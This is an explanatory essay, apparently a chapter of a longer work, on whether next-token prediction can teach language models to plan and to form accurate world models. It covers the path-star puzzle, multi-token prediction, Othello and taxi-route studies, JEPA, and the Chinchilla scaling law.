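Critics often conflate two arguments. One is that mistakes build up as a model writes. The other, stronger argument is that training never teaches the model to look ahead.

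### Do mistakes build up?

The argument about mistakes is best known from the AI researcher Yann LeCun. If a model goes wrong with probability e at each token, it gets through n tokens without a mistake with probability

(1 − e)^n

With e = 0.01, this is 0.37 for 100 tokens and 0.13 for 200. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, trace the idea to earlier work on imitation learning, in which a program learns by copying an expert's actions. They also point out that the formula assumes there is exactly one correct answer and that the model is about equally likely to go wrong at every token, given that all earlier tokens were right.

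Those assumptions rarely hold for ordinary writing, because most texts can continue in many acceptable ways. The model in the Marie Curie example would produce that exact sentence less than once in a thousand attempts, but many of its other sentences could be just as good. If only ten of an answer's hundred tokens can spoil it, the chance of getting all ten right is 0.99^10, or about 0.90.

Mistakes also tend to cluster. Suppose a model makes no mistakes on nine texts out of ten and gets 10% of the tokens wrong on the other one. Its average error rate is still 1%, but about 90% of its 100-token texts contain no mistakes, compared with the 37% the formula would give.

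Models can also correct themselves. If a model notices and repairs nine mistakes out of ten, the effective error rate falls to 0.001, and the chance of a correct 100-token answer rises to 0.90. Bachmann and Nagarajan point out that a separate program could do the same by checking the output, going back to the mistake and trying something else. Both methods require recognizing the mistake, which is easier for a sum than for a drug's dose. The argument therefore still has some force for long outputs that are hard to check and in which every token matters.

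Even then, the formula is of little use for understanding planning, because it starts from a model that predicts each token well. Such a model may have learned a good plan that it sometimes fails to carry out. Bachmann and Nagarajan asked whether the failure could happen earlier, during training, so that the model never learns the plan.

### A puzzle that next-token training fails to teach

They designed a puzzle in which several paths lead out from one central point, like the arms of a star. The model reads a list of the connections in random order, followed by a start and a goal, and has to write out the path between them. A small example with three paths could look like this:

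Connections: E–F, S–G, A–B, H–I, S–D, B–C, G–H, D–E, S–A. Start: S. Goal: F.

The answer is S, D, E, F. The easiest way to find it is to work backwards, since only E leads to F, only D leads to E, and only S leads to D. To write the path forwards, the model has to trace these steps before it writes D.

Teacher forcing removes most of the work, because the model sees the true path up to the token it has to predict.

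| True path so far | Next token | Easiest way to predict it | Loss without planning (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | D | Trace the path back from F | 1.10 |
| S D | E | Look up what follows D | 0 |
| S D E | F | Look up what follows E | 0 |

Bachmann and Nagarajan call the look-up the "Clever Hans cheat", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's involuntary cues. The look-up doesn't work for the first step, because three connections lead out of S. A model that cannot trace the path gives each connection a probability of one third, so its loss on that step is ln 3 ≈ 1.10. It predicts 78% of the tokens correctly on average but gets only a third of the paths entirely right.

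With equal weights, the difficult token is only one of three here, and it would be one of ten on a ten-step path. Once the model has learned the look-up, all the remaining loss falls on the difficult token, so equal weighting does not keep the model from training on it. But the easy tokens no longer teach the model anything about tracing a path. If it had to predict E from the map alone, it would have to learn to go one step back from the goal, which is part of what it needs for D. The look-up lets it predict E without learning this, so it has to discover the whole backward search from the first step alone.

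Bachmann and Nagarajan explain why this could be hard. Suppose a solution requires several operations in sequence, and one wrong operation makes the final answer useless. With ten candidates for each of five operations, there are 10^5 = 100,000 combinations, and the loss doesn't improve until the model finds the right one. They prove that learning time grows exponentially with the number of operations, under assumptions about how the learner searches. A real network might still improve gradually, so the proof is only a possible explanation of why training fails.

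It did fail in their experiments. They trained three models on 200,000 such puzzles: a small GPT-style model, a version of GPT-2 already trained on English text, and Mamba, which has a different architecture. The models learned to solve the training puzzles but did no better than chance on new ones of the same shape. They were right about half the time when the puzzle had two paths and about a fifth of the time when it had five.

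To check that the models were using the look-up, Bachmann and Nagarajan gave them a random first step. The models followed the path from that step to its end almost every time, even when it led away from the goal. The exceptions were maps with many paths, where training was difficult.

The models learned the puzzle easily when they had to write the path backwards, from the goal to the start, because every step is then a look-up. They were therefore capable of the necessary operations, but when trained to write the path forwards, they did not learn to carry them out before writing the first step.

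To remedy the forward version, Bachmann and Nagarajan tried what they call teacherless training, which replaces the true path in the model's input with meaningless placeholders so that the model has to predict every step from the map. On some of the easier maps, the models learned the puzzle and solved new examples. One model learned the steps nearest the goal first, which supports the idea that those steps can teach a model to work backwards. But in most cases the models could not even learn the training puzzles. Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, counts five successes in the fifteen experiments Bachmann and Nagarajan reported.

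### More weight on the difficult token does not help

Frydenlund tested whether giving the first step more weight in the loss would help, using the most extreme version, which is to train a model on that step alone. All 44 attempts failed, on maps with two to five paths.

Equal weighting therefore does not explain why this puzzle is hard. A model that cannot trace a path cannot predict the correct first step better than chance, so giving that step more weight only amplifies the noise. Bachmann and Nagarajan found the same when they ran this test. Their explanation is consistent with this result, because training on the first step alone also removes the training signal that later steps could have provided.

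### When can a model learn the puzzle?

Frydenlund suspected that the way the map was written caused part of the difficulty. When each path's connections stayed together in the list and the question came before the map, a left-to-right model learned the puzzle in every attempt. When the connections were fully shuffled, the same model failed every time. The unshuffled version is much easier because the first step always comes a fixed number of places before the goal.

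A masked model, which can use context from both directions, did much better on shuffled connections. The larger version succeeded in at least 91% of attempts for every number of paths tested, provided that training included each map with more than one goal. Frydenlund also proved that some left-to-right transformer can solve the shuffled puzzle, so the left-to-right models failed to learn a solution that their architecture allows.

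In a later paper, Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, got left-to-right models to learn the shuffled version too. The models saw new maps throughout training, so they could not get by on memorizing old ones. Ordinary training still failed, even on maps with only nine points. But models could learn small maps after any one of several changes:

- hiding some of the true path in the model's input, or replacing parts of it with random points
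- choosing the goal from anywhere along the path instead of always using the end
- mixing maps with paths of different lengths
- training on maps that branch like trees, then testing on stars
- training the model at each step to rank all the remaining points on the path in order, ahead of every other point

Several of these changes leave the look-up available, so the shortcut alone does not prevent learning. Frydenlund argues that they all work by giving the model easier versions of the same problem. In the example above, if the goal is D, the first step is the goal itself. If the goal is E, the model has to go back one step, and if it is F, two. The model can learn the search in stages, much as a network that can already square numbers learns x^8 more easily.

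The puzzle may not be a good test of planning. In another experiment, Frydenlund had models first write out the starting point and end point of every path on the map. The models learned to list the starting points but not to match them to the right end points, and only 4 of 80 attempts solved the puzzle. Matching them only requires following connections, so the models were failing at something more basic than choosing between paths. Frydenlund concludes that the hard part is reconstructing a path from shuffled connections.

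None of the remedies worked reliably as the maps grew, and the experiments covered at most five paths or 15 points per path. Frydenlund mentions that other researchers used more varied graphs and also found that transformers struggled to search larger ones. The original puzzle shows that next-token training can miss a simple solution, though later work found that this failure depends heavily on which examples the model sees.

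It is much less clear what this means for ordinary text. Bachmann and Nagarajan suggest, without testing it, that a model trained on novels might learn to write an ending that follows from the conflict and the backstory, but not to plan the backstory before introducing the conflict. Frydenlund conjectures that complex tasks suffer much less, since small changes were enough to make even the puzzle learnable. One reason to think Frydenlund is right is that ordinary text also includes jokes, anecdotes and short stories, which require the same kind of planning as novels, but over shorter distances.

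*Roll the Dice & Look Before You Leap* (Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested models on more open-ended tasks. The models had to invent new examples of a pattern, such as a shuffled list of connections that would form a closed loop when put in the right order. An answer counted only if it was valid, new and different from the model's other answers. To write such a list, a model has to settle on a loop before writing the first connection. Models trained to predict several tokens at once did better than models trained to predict only the next one. The tasks were artificial, but the results suggest that next-token training can be a handicap even when there are many right answers.

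### A model that plans its rhymes

The best evidence that such models can plan comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), in which Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic studied how the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku writes the second line of a rhyming couplet. In their example, the first line ended in "grab it". At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, they found internal activity that represented "rabbit" and "habit" as possible last words.

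They then changed this activity to test whether it affected what the model wrote. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they inserted the idea of "green", it wrote a different line that led naturally to "green". The intended last word therefore influenced the words before it, which is planning in a modest but real sense.

Next-token training could teach a model to plan rhymes because a poet who wants to end a line on "rabbit" chooses the earlier words to fit. A model that can guess the rhyme, even roughly, will predict those words slightly better. In the star puzzle, by contrast, tracing half the path doesn't improve the prediction of the first step. This difference may explain why next-token training teaches models to plan rhymes but not to solve the star puzzle.

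Claude 3.5 Haiku went through post-training, which may have contributed to this ability. Planning the end of a line is also much easier than planning a novel. But the experiment still refutes the strong claim that a model that writes one token at a time cannot plan ahead.

### Predicting more than the next token

If later tokens can teach a model to look ahead, developers could train it to predict them directly. Gloeckle, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues (2024) did this in *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction*. They added four small output heads to a model, each of which predicts one of the next four tokens from the same internal state. After "Marie Curie was", the model would have to predict "born", "in", "Warsaw" and the full stop all at once. The Chinese company DeepSeek used a related method for DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024. An extra module in that model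 builds on the first prediction to predict the token after the next one.

Researchers have since tried several other training targets. Jiang, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned existing models to predict blocks of four tokens, sometimes with part of the context hidden (*On the Information Loss of Multi-Token Prediction*, 2026). Zhang, Zhang and colleagues trained models to predict both the next token and an internal representation of it (*NITP*, 2026). Peng, Gigant and Quesnelle first trained models to predict groups of tokens regardless of order (*Efficient Pre-Training with Token Superposition*, 2026). Iyer, Somani and colleagues accepted synonyms and broader terms as correct answers (*Beyond Tokens*, 2026).

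The table compares these methods with next-token training. Some of the models activate only part of their parameters for each token, so they need less compute to run than models of the same size that activate all of them.

| What the model predicts | Extra cost in training | Largest model | Result compared with next-token training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next four tokens | No extra time reported | 13 billion parameters | Solved 12% more problems on one programming test and 17% more on another |
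| Next two tokens (DeepSeek-V3) | One extra module | 671 billion (37 billion active) | Better on most tests, in smaller trial models |
| Blocks of four tokens, in fine-tuning | Three extra output heads | 8 billion | Average on six tests up 0.9 to 5.9 points |
| The same blocks, also with part of the context hidden | 26–50% more time than for the blocks alone | 8 billion | Average on six tests up 1.3 to 7.8 points |
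| Next token and its internal representation | About 2% more computation | 9 billion (1 billion active) | Average on 13 tests up 2.7 points |
| Groups of tokens at first, then next tokens | About twice as much text | 10 billion (1 billion active) | Slightly lower loss in 39% of the processor time |
| A noun, its synonyms or broader terms | Finding the alternatives | 8 billion | Mixed |

Richer targets can evidently improve a model, often with little overhead. But most of these tests measure knowledge, mathematics, programming or short-text classification, so the gains are not direct evidence of better planning.

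### Several tokens at once

Multi-token prediction has the best record at large scale, but it can also make models faster, so a company might adopt it for speed alone rather than for any benefit to planning. The model can use the extra predictions as a draft of the next few tokens, then check them in a single step instead of writing them one by one. In the experiments by Jiang and colleagues, this made their models 1.4 to 1.9 times as fast at solving mathematics problems. Peng and colleagues note that the method has had limited benefit for smaller models.

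Jiang and colleagues analyzed what a model can lose by treating a text as a series of separate blocks. Their measure is the uncertainty about each block, given only the question, added up over all the blocks, minus the uncertainty about the whole answer. If T₁, T₂ and so on are the blocks of the correct answer and X is the question, the difference is

Δ = Σ I(block T_m ; all earlier blocks | X)

where I stands for mutual information, the amount that knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose that an answer consists of two words, and that it is "yes yes" half the time and "no no" the other half. Each word on its own has one bit of uncertainty, which makes two bits in total. The whole answer has only one bit, because the first word determines the second. If each word is its own block, Δ is therefore one bit.

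Δ depends only on the text and on where the blocks begin and end, so better training cannot reduce it. It is better understood as a measure of how strongly the parts of an answer depend on each other. It doesn't show that predicting several tokens is worse than predicting one, because the same formula gives a larger or equal value for blocks of one token. In the example, Δ is zero if the two words form a single block.

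Jiang and colleagues wanted to solve the familiar problem of mistakes building up. They trained models to predict the same tokens twice, once from the full context and once with random parts of it hidden, so that the models would cope better with mistakes in their own earlier blocks.

The hidden context helped on average, but not consistently. Compared with ordinary multi-token training, it raised the average score across six tests for four of the five models, by 0.2 to 2.5 points, and slightly lowered it for the fifth. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, it helped only one of the five. Much of the gain in the larger models came from the four tests that ask for short classifications, which leave little room for mistakes to build up. Models trained only with hidden context got almost every mathematics problem wrong, so the full context was still essential.

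Predicting further ahead can also teach a model things that are false. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) shows this with two routes, A to C to E and B to D to E. A very simple model learned only the connections in the data when trained to predict one step ahead, but when trained to predict two, it also strengthened the connection from A to D, which does not exist. C and D both lead to E, so training the model to get from A to E through C also made D look like a good next step from A.

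The same effect can be useful. Zhong and colleagues studied a small transformer trained to find routes, comparing its internal states at pairs of points where the next step differed but the one after it was the same. On random graphs, the average similarity of these states was 0.05 with next-token training and 0.23 when the model was trained to predict two tokens. Grouping situations by where they lead should help with planning if the model still retains information about which steps are possible.

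To prevent false connections, Zhong and colleagues also trained the model to match its predicted internal states to the ones it later reached. They report fewer illegal steps, but tested the method only on small graphs and taxi routes. A writing model might make a similar mistake if it learned how stories end without learning which events can lead to those endings.

### Representations and groups of tokens

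Zhang and colleagues look only one token ahead but ask the model to predict more about that token. The usual target is a single entry in the vocabulary, so "bank" is the same target whether the text is about money or a river. A model's early layers already distinguish the two meanings. Zhang and colleagues therefore use the early layers' representation of the next token as a second target and add its loss to the usual one:

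total loss = next-token loss + λ × (1 − cosine similarity)

The cosine similarity is 1 when the predicted and actual representations point in the same direction. The weight λ sets how much the second target counts, and values around 1 worked best in the experiments. The extra part is used only during training, so running the model takes no more compute than before.

Their largest model improved on 12 of 13 tests. Its score on MMLU-Pro, a difficult test of knowledge and reasoning, rose from 15.3% to 21.0%. In a smaller model, predicting the representation of the next token raised the average on five tests from 21.1% to 23.6%, while predicting that of the current token lowered it to 18.8%. The gain comes from predicting ahead and not just from having a second target. Zhang and colleagues also report that their method improved the representations without changing the ordinary loss on new text,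 so two models can predict the next token about equally well and still differ in what they have learned.

Peng and colleagues' method gives up detail to save computation. In the first phase of training, it averages the representations of, for example, 16 neighbouring tokens and has the model predict which tokens will appear in the next group of 16, in any order. The model gets through 16 times as much text for the same computation. After this phase alone, it would write nonsense because it has not learned the order of the tokens. The second phase is therefore ordinary next-token training.

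Peng and colleagues' largest model reached a loss of 2.236 in 4,768 processor-hours, while ordinary training took 12,311 processor-hours to reach 2.252. But their model used 2 trillion tokens of text and the ordinary one about 1 trillion. When they trained 3-billion-parameter models on the same 105 billion tokens, the ordinary model had the lower loss, 2.640 against 2.676, although it took two and a half times as long. Predicting groups of tokens therefore saves time when there is plenty of text, but next-token training reaches a lower loss on the same amount of text.

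### Concepts instead of words

Iyer and colleagues object that next-token prediction counts "mother" as a mistake when the text has "mom". For each noun in their training sentences, they collected alternatives from a dictionary or from another language model. Some were synonyms and others were broader terms, such as "dessert" for "cake". In one version of their method, the loss is the average over all the accepted words:

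loss = −(1/k) × Σ ln p(word), summed over the k accepted words

If the accepted words are "mom", "mommy" and "mother", this loss is lowest when each has a probability of one third, regardless of how often writers use each one. The model therefore learns to treat the words as interchangeable and loses information about style. Another version used ordinary training on copies of each sentence with different nouns.

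Iyer and colleagues started from Llama-3-8B, an already pre-trained model, and trained it further on only about 8,000 sentences. They then fine-tuned it on seven classification tasks. They state that their concept-trained models were consistently better than those trained on next tokens, but their detailed results are more mixed. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, one of the next-token models scored 87.2%, while most of the concept-trained ones scored lower and several were close to the 33% expected from guessing. They also trained 32 concept models and only eight next-token ones, so the best concept model was more likely to come out ahead by luck.

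They also found that some concept-trained models predicted the original text better than the next-token models did. This is surprising because next-token models are trained to do exactly that. One possible explanation is that the next-token models memorized their training sentences after seeing them repeatedly without variation.

The larger difficulty is deciding which words mean the same thing. Iyer and colleagues give "pie" and "cookie" as synonyms of "cake", but swapping them may be harmless in a story and not in a recipe. In the warning "Patients on this drug should not take ibuprofen", replacing "ibuprofen" with the broader term "painkiller" would forbid safe medicines, and replacing it with "paracetamol" would make the warning wrong. Next-token prediction can penalize harmless changes of wording, but it keeps distinctions that a list of synonyms would remove.

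## Can predicting text produce an accurate model of the world?

Training on text can give a model an accurate representation of parts of the world, but a model can also predict very well without one. Some models gave almost perfect driving directions although their implied street map was impossible. Another model predicted the positions of planets without learning the law of gravity.

In this debate, a world model is an internal representation of the things a text is about and how they change. For a list of chess moves, it would include where the pieces are.

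### Why prediction might require understanding

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, gave the best-known argument that predicting text can produce an accurate model of the world. He made it in a conversation with Nvidia's Jensen Huang the day after GPT-4's release, transcribed in *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023). In his example, a model has read a detective novel up to the last page, where the detective is about to name the murderer. To predict the name, the model has to work out from the clues who did it. Sutskever called text "a projection of the world" and argued that the better a network predicts text, the more accurately it represents the people and events behind it.

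He also described early evidence from before the first GPT, when OpenAI trained a small network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. The researchers found a single unit that tracked whether a review was positive or negative, although nobody had labelled the reviews. This makes sense because pleased and angry customers use different words.

The writer Gwern developed the argument further in an essay on GPT-3, *The Scaling Hypothesis*. A model first learns which letters are common, then which words exist, then which words occur together. After that, its remaining errors increasingly involve facts and reasoning, such as whether a character who died ten sentences ago can speak. Memorizing examples also stops working at some point. There are a million sums of two numbers below 1,000, so a general method for adding eventually takes up less of the model's capacity than a table of answers.

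These later improvements barely change the loss. One of Gwern's examples is "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream". A model that can't tell whether "he" or "she" comes next loses one bit on this 73-character sentence, or about 0.014 bits per character. Gwern argues that the last small reductions in the loss are the most valuable, because they require the most intelligence.

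Weighting all tokens equally makes next-token prediction a slow way to learn detective work. In a novel of 100,000 tokens, going from a blind guess among ten suspects to certainty about the murderer lowers the average loss by 2.3/100,000, or 0.000023 nats. One novel therefore provides almost no training signal for it. The argument that prediction teaches such reasoning depends on the same reasoning being useful in many other texts.

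### Can a model surpass the people it learns from?

A common objection is that a model trained to predict what people write can at best become as good as those people. Sutskever rejected this in an interview with Patel. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, replied in his 2023 post *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that predicting a text can be much harder than writing it.

Suppose a web page lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by the two primes. The writer can choose 53 and 61 and multiply them to get 3,233. The model is given 3,233 first and has to factor it, which becomes extremely difficult when the primes are large. A scientist writing a results section only has to report what the experiment showed, but a model predicting that section has to anticipate the result. Better predictions therefore continue to lower the loss after a model has reached human ability.

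Yudkowsky also claimed that the training task is harder than being a human. Some commenters on the post accepted that the objective has no ceiling at human ability but disputed this comparison. They argued that the lowest possible loss is weak evidence of the loss a particular system will reach. They added that people also face tasks with no ceiling at human ability, such as playing chess or calculating the digits of pi.

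Chess provides a direct test of whether a model can outperform the people it learned from. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 50 million parameters on games from the website Lichess, written as lists of moves. They never showed the models a board or told them the rules. Each model saw only games between players rated up to a set limit. The models with limits of 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500.

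They did so only at a low temperature, a setting that makes a program choose the most probable token almost every time instead of drawing tokens in proportion to their probabilities. This works like a majority vote among the players. Suppose that in some position each player finds the best move 40% of the time and makes each of three mistakes 20% of the time. A model that learns these probabilities and draws from them also finds the best move 40% of the time, but a model that always picks the most probable move finds it every time.

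Zhang and colleagues proved that sampling from the learned probabilities can't beat the best player in the data if every player contributes equally in every position. Their proof assumes that the model has learned the probabilities perfectly, so any improvement on that player comes from how someone uses the model, not from reducing the loss further.

A majority vote removes mistakes that differ from player to player but keeps those that most players share. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to a lack of diversity in its data. The experiment shows that imitation can sometimes exceed its source, but majority voting would not produce a strategy that none of the players ever used.

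### How close to perfect does prediction have to be?

The case for prediction is strongest for a model that predicts almost perfectly, and real models fall short of that. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) argues that a model can't reach the minimum loss without learning all the useful information in the text, but that on the way there it can memorize passages and use superficial correlations. For example, it could often identify the culprit in a detective novel by guessing the character whom the author has kept in the background.

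Gwern called the argument "logically impeccable" but compared it with algorithms that can solve any problem in theory but would need a computer larger than the universe. A language model might need more text than exists, or use all its capacity on surface details. Gwern thought GPT-3's success had largely answered these doubts. A reply to him, *larger language models may disappoint you*, objects that we can't infer from a result about perfect prediction when a model will be close enough to perfect. The main reason to expect further gains is then that GPT-3 was smarter than GPT-2.

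In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) formalized the gap between predicting the next token well and modeling the world accurately, for worlds with a finite number of states and fixed rules, such as board games and street maps. They proved that a model has recovered the rules if it correctly identifies every possible next token after every valid sequence. A model that is only nearly right may have recovered almost none of the rules.

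Their example is a version of Connect 4 in which two players drop disks into seven columns until the board is full. Any column is a legal move until it fills up. If the columns are 1,000 disks high, a program that contains no information about the board and gives each column a probability of one seventh will suggest a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

There is a similar gap for the meanings of words. Wang (2026), in *Learning Representations through Token Prediction*, studied embeddings, the lists of numbers with which a model represents tokens. He proved that accurate prediction places two tokens close together if they appear in similar contexts. The possible error in this match is

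√(ε / p)

where ε is the model's average prediction error and p is the frequency of the rarer token. For a token that makes up one in 100,000, keeping the possible error down to 0.1 requires an average loss within about 0.0000001 nats of the minimum. This is a worst-case bound, so real models may do far better. But a good average loss guarantees least about rare words, the same words that a limited model has least reason to learn.

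### Othello, taxis and planets

The best-known evidence that prediction can produce a world model comes from the board game Othello. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small GPT-style model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves without showing it a board. They then trained a separate program, called a probe, that used the model's internal activity to identify which squares were empty and which player held the others. When the researchers altered this activity to represent a different board, the model predicted moves that suited the new board. The model had therefore learned to represent the board and was using that representation to predict moves.

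The taxi experiment by Vafa and colleagues shows why such evidence can still be misleading. They turned taxi rides in Manhattan into lists of directions and trained models to predict the next turn. The real street network had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. The models predicted a valid turn nearly 100% of the time and usually found the shortest route, and probe results suggested that their internal activity encoded the taxi's location.

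Vafa and colleagues then examined longer continuations. Two routes that reach the same intersection on the way to the same destination should allow the same continuations, and routes that reach different intersections should differ in at least one. The models failed these tests. The street map that the researchers reconstructed from the models' directions had streets running in impossible directions and crossing above other streets. These errors affected navigation, which broke down when the researchers added detours.

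Zhong and colleagues found something similar inside models trained on small artificial street networks. Their next-token model found valid routes about 97% of the time. But when two routes had the same goal and the same next position, the model's internal states had an average similarity of only 0.22, compared with 0.03 for unrelated states and the 1 that identical states would have. Four-token prediction combined with their method for preventing false connections raised this to 0.38. The model had partly merged its internal states for routes that lead to the same situation, but they were still quite different.

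Kepler could predict where the planets would be, and Newton later found the law of gravity that explained why. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) revisited this step by simulating 10 million solar systems and training a 109-million-parameter model to predict the planets' positions. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the positions.

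They then fine-tuned the model to predict the gravitational force on each planet. Newton's law is

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. The force predictions were poor. When a program searched for a formula that fitted them, it found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't even depend on distance. The same program found Newton's law when applied to a comparison model that had the true masses, positions and velocities as its input.

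That comparison was somewhat unfair to the orbit model. A planet's own mass hardly affects its path, because the sun pulls harder on a heavier planet but that planet is also harder to move, and the simulation left out the planets' effects on each other. The positions therefore contained very little information about one of the masses in the formula. But they did give the distance to the sun, and three of the five formulas left it out.

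Vafa and colleagues also returned to Othello. They gave every possible board a random label of 0 or 1, fine-tuned models on a few labelled games and checked how the models labelled new games. A model that generalizes from the board should give the same label to two games that reach the same board, and should often give different labels to games that reach different boards. The table shows scores for three of the five types of model they tested, where 1 is perfect.

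| Model | Same board treated alike, without pre-training | After pre-training | Different boards told apart, without pre-training | After pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| Mamba | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| LSTM | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.61 |

Learning to predict moves made all three models worse at telling different boards apart, and it helped only two of them treat identical boards alike. The models tended to confuse boards that allow the same legal moves. One model had learned only as much about the board as it needed to predict the next move. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned it to write out the board, it often got some squares wrong but produced a board with the same legal moves as the real one.

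This is compatible with the original Othello experiment, because a model can contain information that a probe finds but not rely on it when learning something new. The fine-tuning test measures that reliance, which matters more to anyone who wants to adapt a model to a new task. In these experiments, the models that did better on the test also did better at learning other facts about the board.

It is unclear how far these failures apply to large language models. The orbit model was trained only on orbits, and nothing in its training required it to calculate a force. The web also contains physics problems, engineering manuals and descriptions of falling objects, and a shortcut that works for one of these will often fail for another. Gwern argues that this variety forces a model trained on the web to give up shortcuts. But the web also contains Newton's formula, so a language model's ability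 to state the law doesn't show that it can use the law in an unfamiliar situation.

### What can a model learn without seeing anything?

The GPT-3 paper's third premise was that models trained on text lack other experience of the world. Brown and colleagues cited *Experience Grounds Language* (2020), in which Yonatan Bisk and colleagues argued that fully learning language also requires perception, physical action and social interaction.

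Sutskever answered that this is a matter of degree. Models trained only on text learn that red is more like orange than like blue. He said visual information enters text slowly, so a model needs a lot of text to learn it. Wang's theorem suggests how a model could learn which colors are similar, since writers use the names of similar colors in similar contexts. A model can train on trillions of words, whereas a person hears only about a billion in a lifetime and has to learn much of what they know by looking.

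Sutskever said that images teach a model things that text doesn't capture, and that vision is useful in itself. Speaking from memory, he said that GPT-4 scored around 20% on an American high-school mathematics competition with text alone and 40% with vision. Many of the problems include diagrams, though, and much of the improvement may have come from being able to see them. The higher score is therefore not good evidence that training on images helped GPT-4 understand text better.

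Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has a different objection, that language models learn to predict what people would say instead of what would happen. Yudkowsky's examples partly answer this, because the next words in a news story or a results section depend on what happened, so predicting them well requires predicting events. However, a model in pre-training can't try something and observe the result. It learns only from outcomes that somebody wrote down. Training it on rewards for its own actions would address this more directly than adding pictures.

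The GPT-3 paper, "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners," suggests adding other modalities, such as images. This can work without changing the training objective. Sutskever still described GPT-4 as a very good next-word predictor that could also take in images. Others want to change the objective itself.

### Predicting representations instead of tokens

Yann LeCun is the best-known advocate of one alternative, the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. A JEPA learns from pairs of related inputs, such as two photographs of the same street. It turns each input into an embedding and learns to make the embeddings of a pair match, or to predict one from the other. It doesn't have to reproduce the photographs, so it can ignore details such as the exact pattern of leaves on a tree. Giving every input the same embedding would also make all pairs match, so a second term in the loss prevents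 this.

Balestriero and LeCun argued in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (October 2026) that next-token prediction is already a JEPA, but with badly chosen pairs. Each pair is the beginning of a text and its continuation. These share a subject, but also an author, a style and a choice of words, so the model uses part of its embedding to represent features unrelated to the scene the text describes. Two people's captions for the same photograph make a better pair because they share only the scene.

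One hypothesis is that models trained separately on text and on images come to represent the world in the same way as they get larger. Balestriero and LeCun proved this for an idealized JEPA. If the training pairs for text and for images connect the same situations in the world, the two models learn the same embeddings except for a rotation. The proof assumes unlimited data and a world with a finite number of states.

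One test of the idea used 1,024 images with matching texts to measure how closely text models agree with DINOv2, a model trained only on images. For each pair, the test compares the text's ten nearest neighbors in the text model with the image's ten nearest neighbors in DINOv2 and calculates the share they have in common. Unrelated models would score about 0.01.

| Text model | Training text | Agreement with DINOv2 |
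|---|---|---|
| Next-token prediction | 900 million samples from web images | 0.111 |
| JEPA with paired texts | 21.6 million samples from the same source | 0.109 |
| JEPA with paired texts, 109 million parameters | 900 million samples from the same source | 0.184 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, a large language model | About 18 trillion tokens of general text | 0.154 |

Next-token prediction needed 42 times as many samples as the JEPA to reach about the same agreement with DINOv2. With the full set of samples, the JEPA scored higher than a language model more than 600 times its size. Balestriero and LeCun call next-token prediction "a remarkably inefficient route" to representations that agree across text and images.

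The comparison on the same source of text is good evidence for that claim. The comparison with Qwen is less fair, because the JEPA trained on texts that accompany images and the test measures agreement about images. Qwen also had to learn programming, history and mathematics, which do little for its score here. Even in the best result, the two models share fewer than two of ten neighbors on average, so they still represent the world quite differently.

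The paired texts also contain information that ordinary text lacks, namely which texts describe the same scene. The web provides this information for many photographs, but rarely for a proof or a drug leaflet. Part of the JEPA's advantage may therefore come from better data instead of a better objective, much as Rho-1 gained most of its advantage from its chosen reference text. Balestriero and LeCun emphasize the choice of pairs. By their definition, DINOv2 has badly chosen pairs too, because it learns from different crops of the same photograph.

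This JEPA was trained only on text, while GPT-4 was also trained on images but still predicted the next word. Changing the objective and adding other kinds of data are therefore separate decisions, and evidence that one helps does not show that the other does.

Agreement with an image model also doesn't show that a JEPA has learned how the world works. The JEPA could group pictures of planets with texts about planets and still fail the test on gravity. LeCun and others also propose JEPAs that predict how a situation will change after an action. These would match that test more closely, but the October paper's theory doesn't cover them.

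A JEPA also discards information needed for generating text. Two captions can describe the same scene in different words, and the training encourages the model to ignore the difference. This is fine for matching texts to pictures, but writing requires choosing particular words. When Balestriero and LeCun built a system to caption images, they connected their image models to a language model, which wrote the text.

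## How far can the prediction loss fall, and what does a lower loss buy?

According to the best-known scaling law, a hundred times more computation would lower the loss of a 70-billion-parameter model from about 1.94 to about 1.81 nats per token, and no amount of scale would bring it below about 1.69. Predicting what such a model could do is much harder, because a change too small to notice in the average loss can determine whether a model solves a problem.

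### The formula and its constants

The law comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted the final losses with

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. A/N^a is the extra loss from the model's finite size, and B/D^b is the extra loss from training on a finite amount of text. E is the irreducible loss, which would remain even if model size and training text were unlimited. The long tail of rare skills may explain why the other two terms fall as power laws. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

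Hoffmann and colleagues used their results to design Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. For this model the formula gives

406.4 / (7 × 10^10)^0.34 = 0.083

410.7 / (1.4 × 10^12)^0.28 = 0.163

L = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

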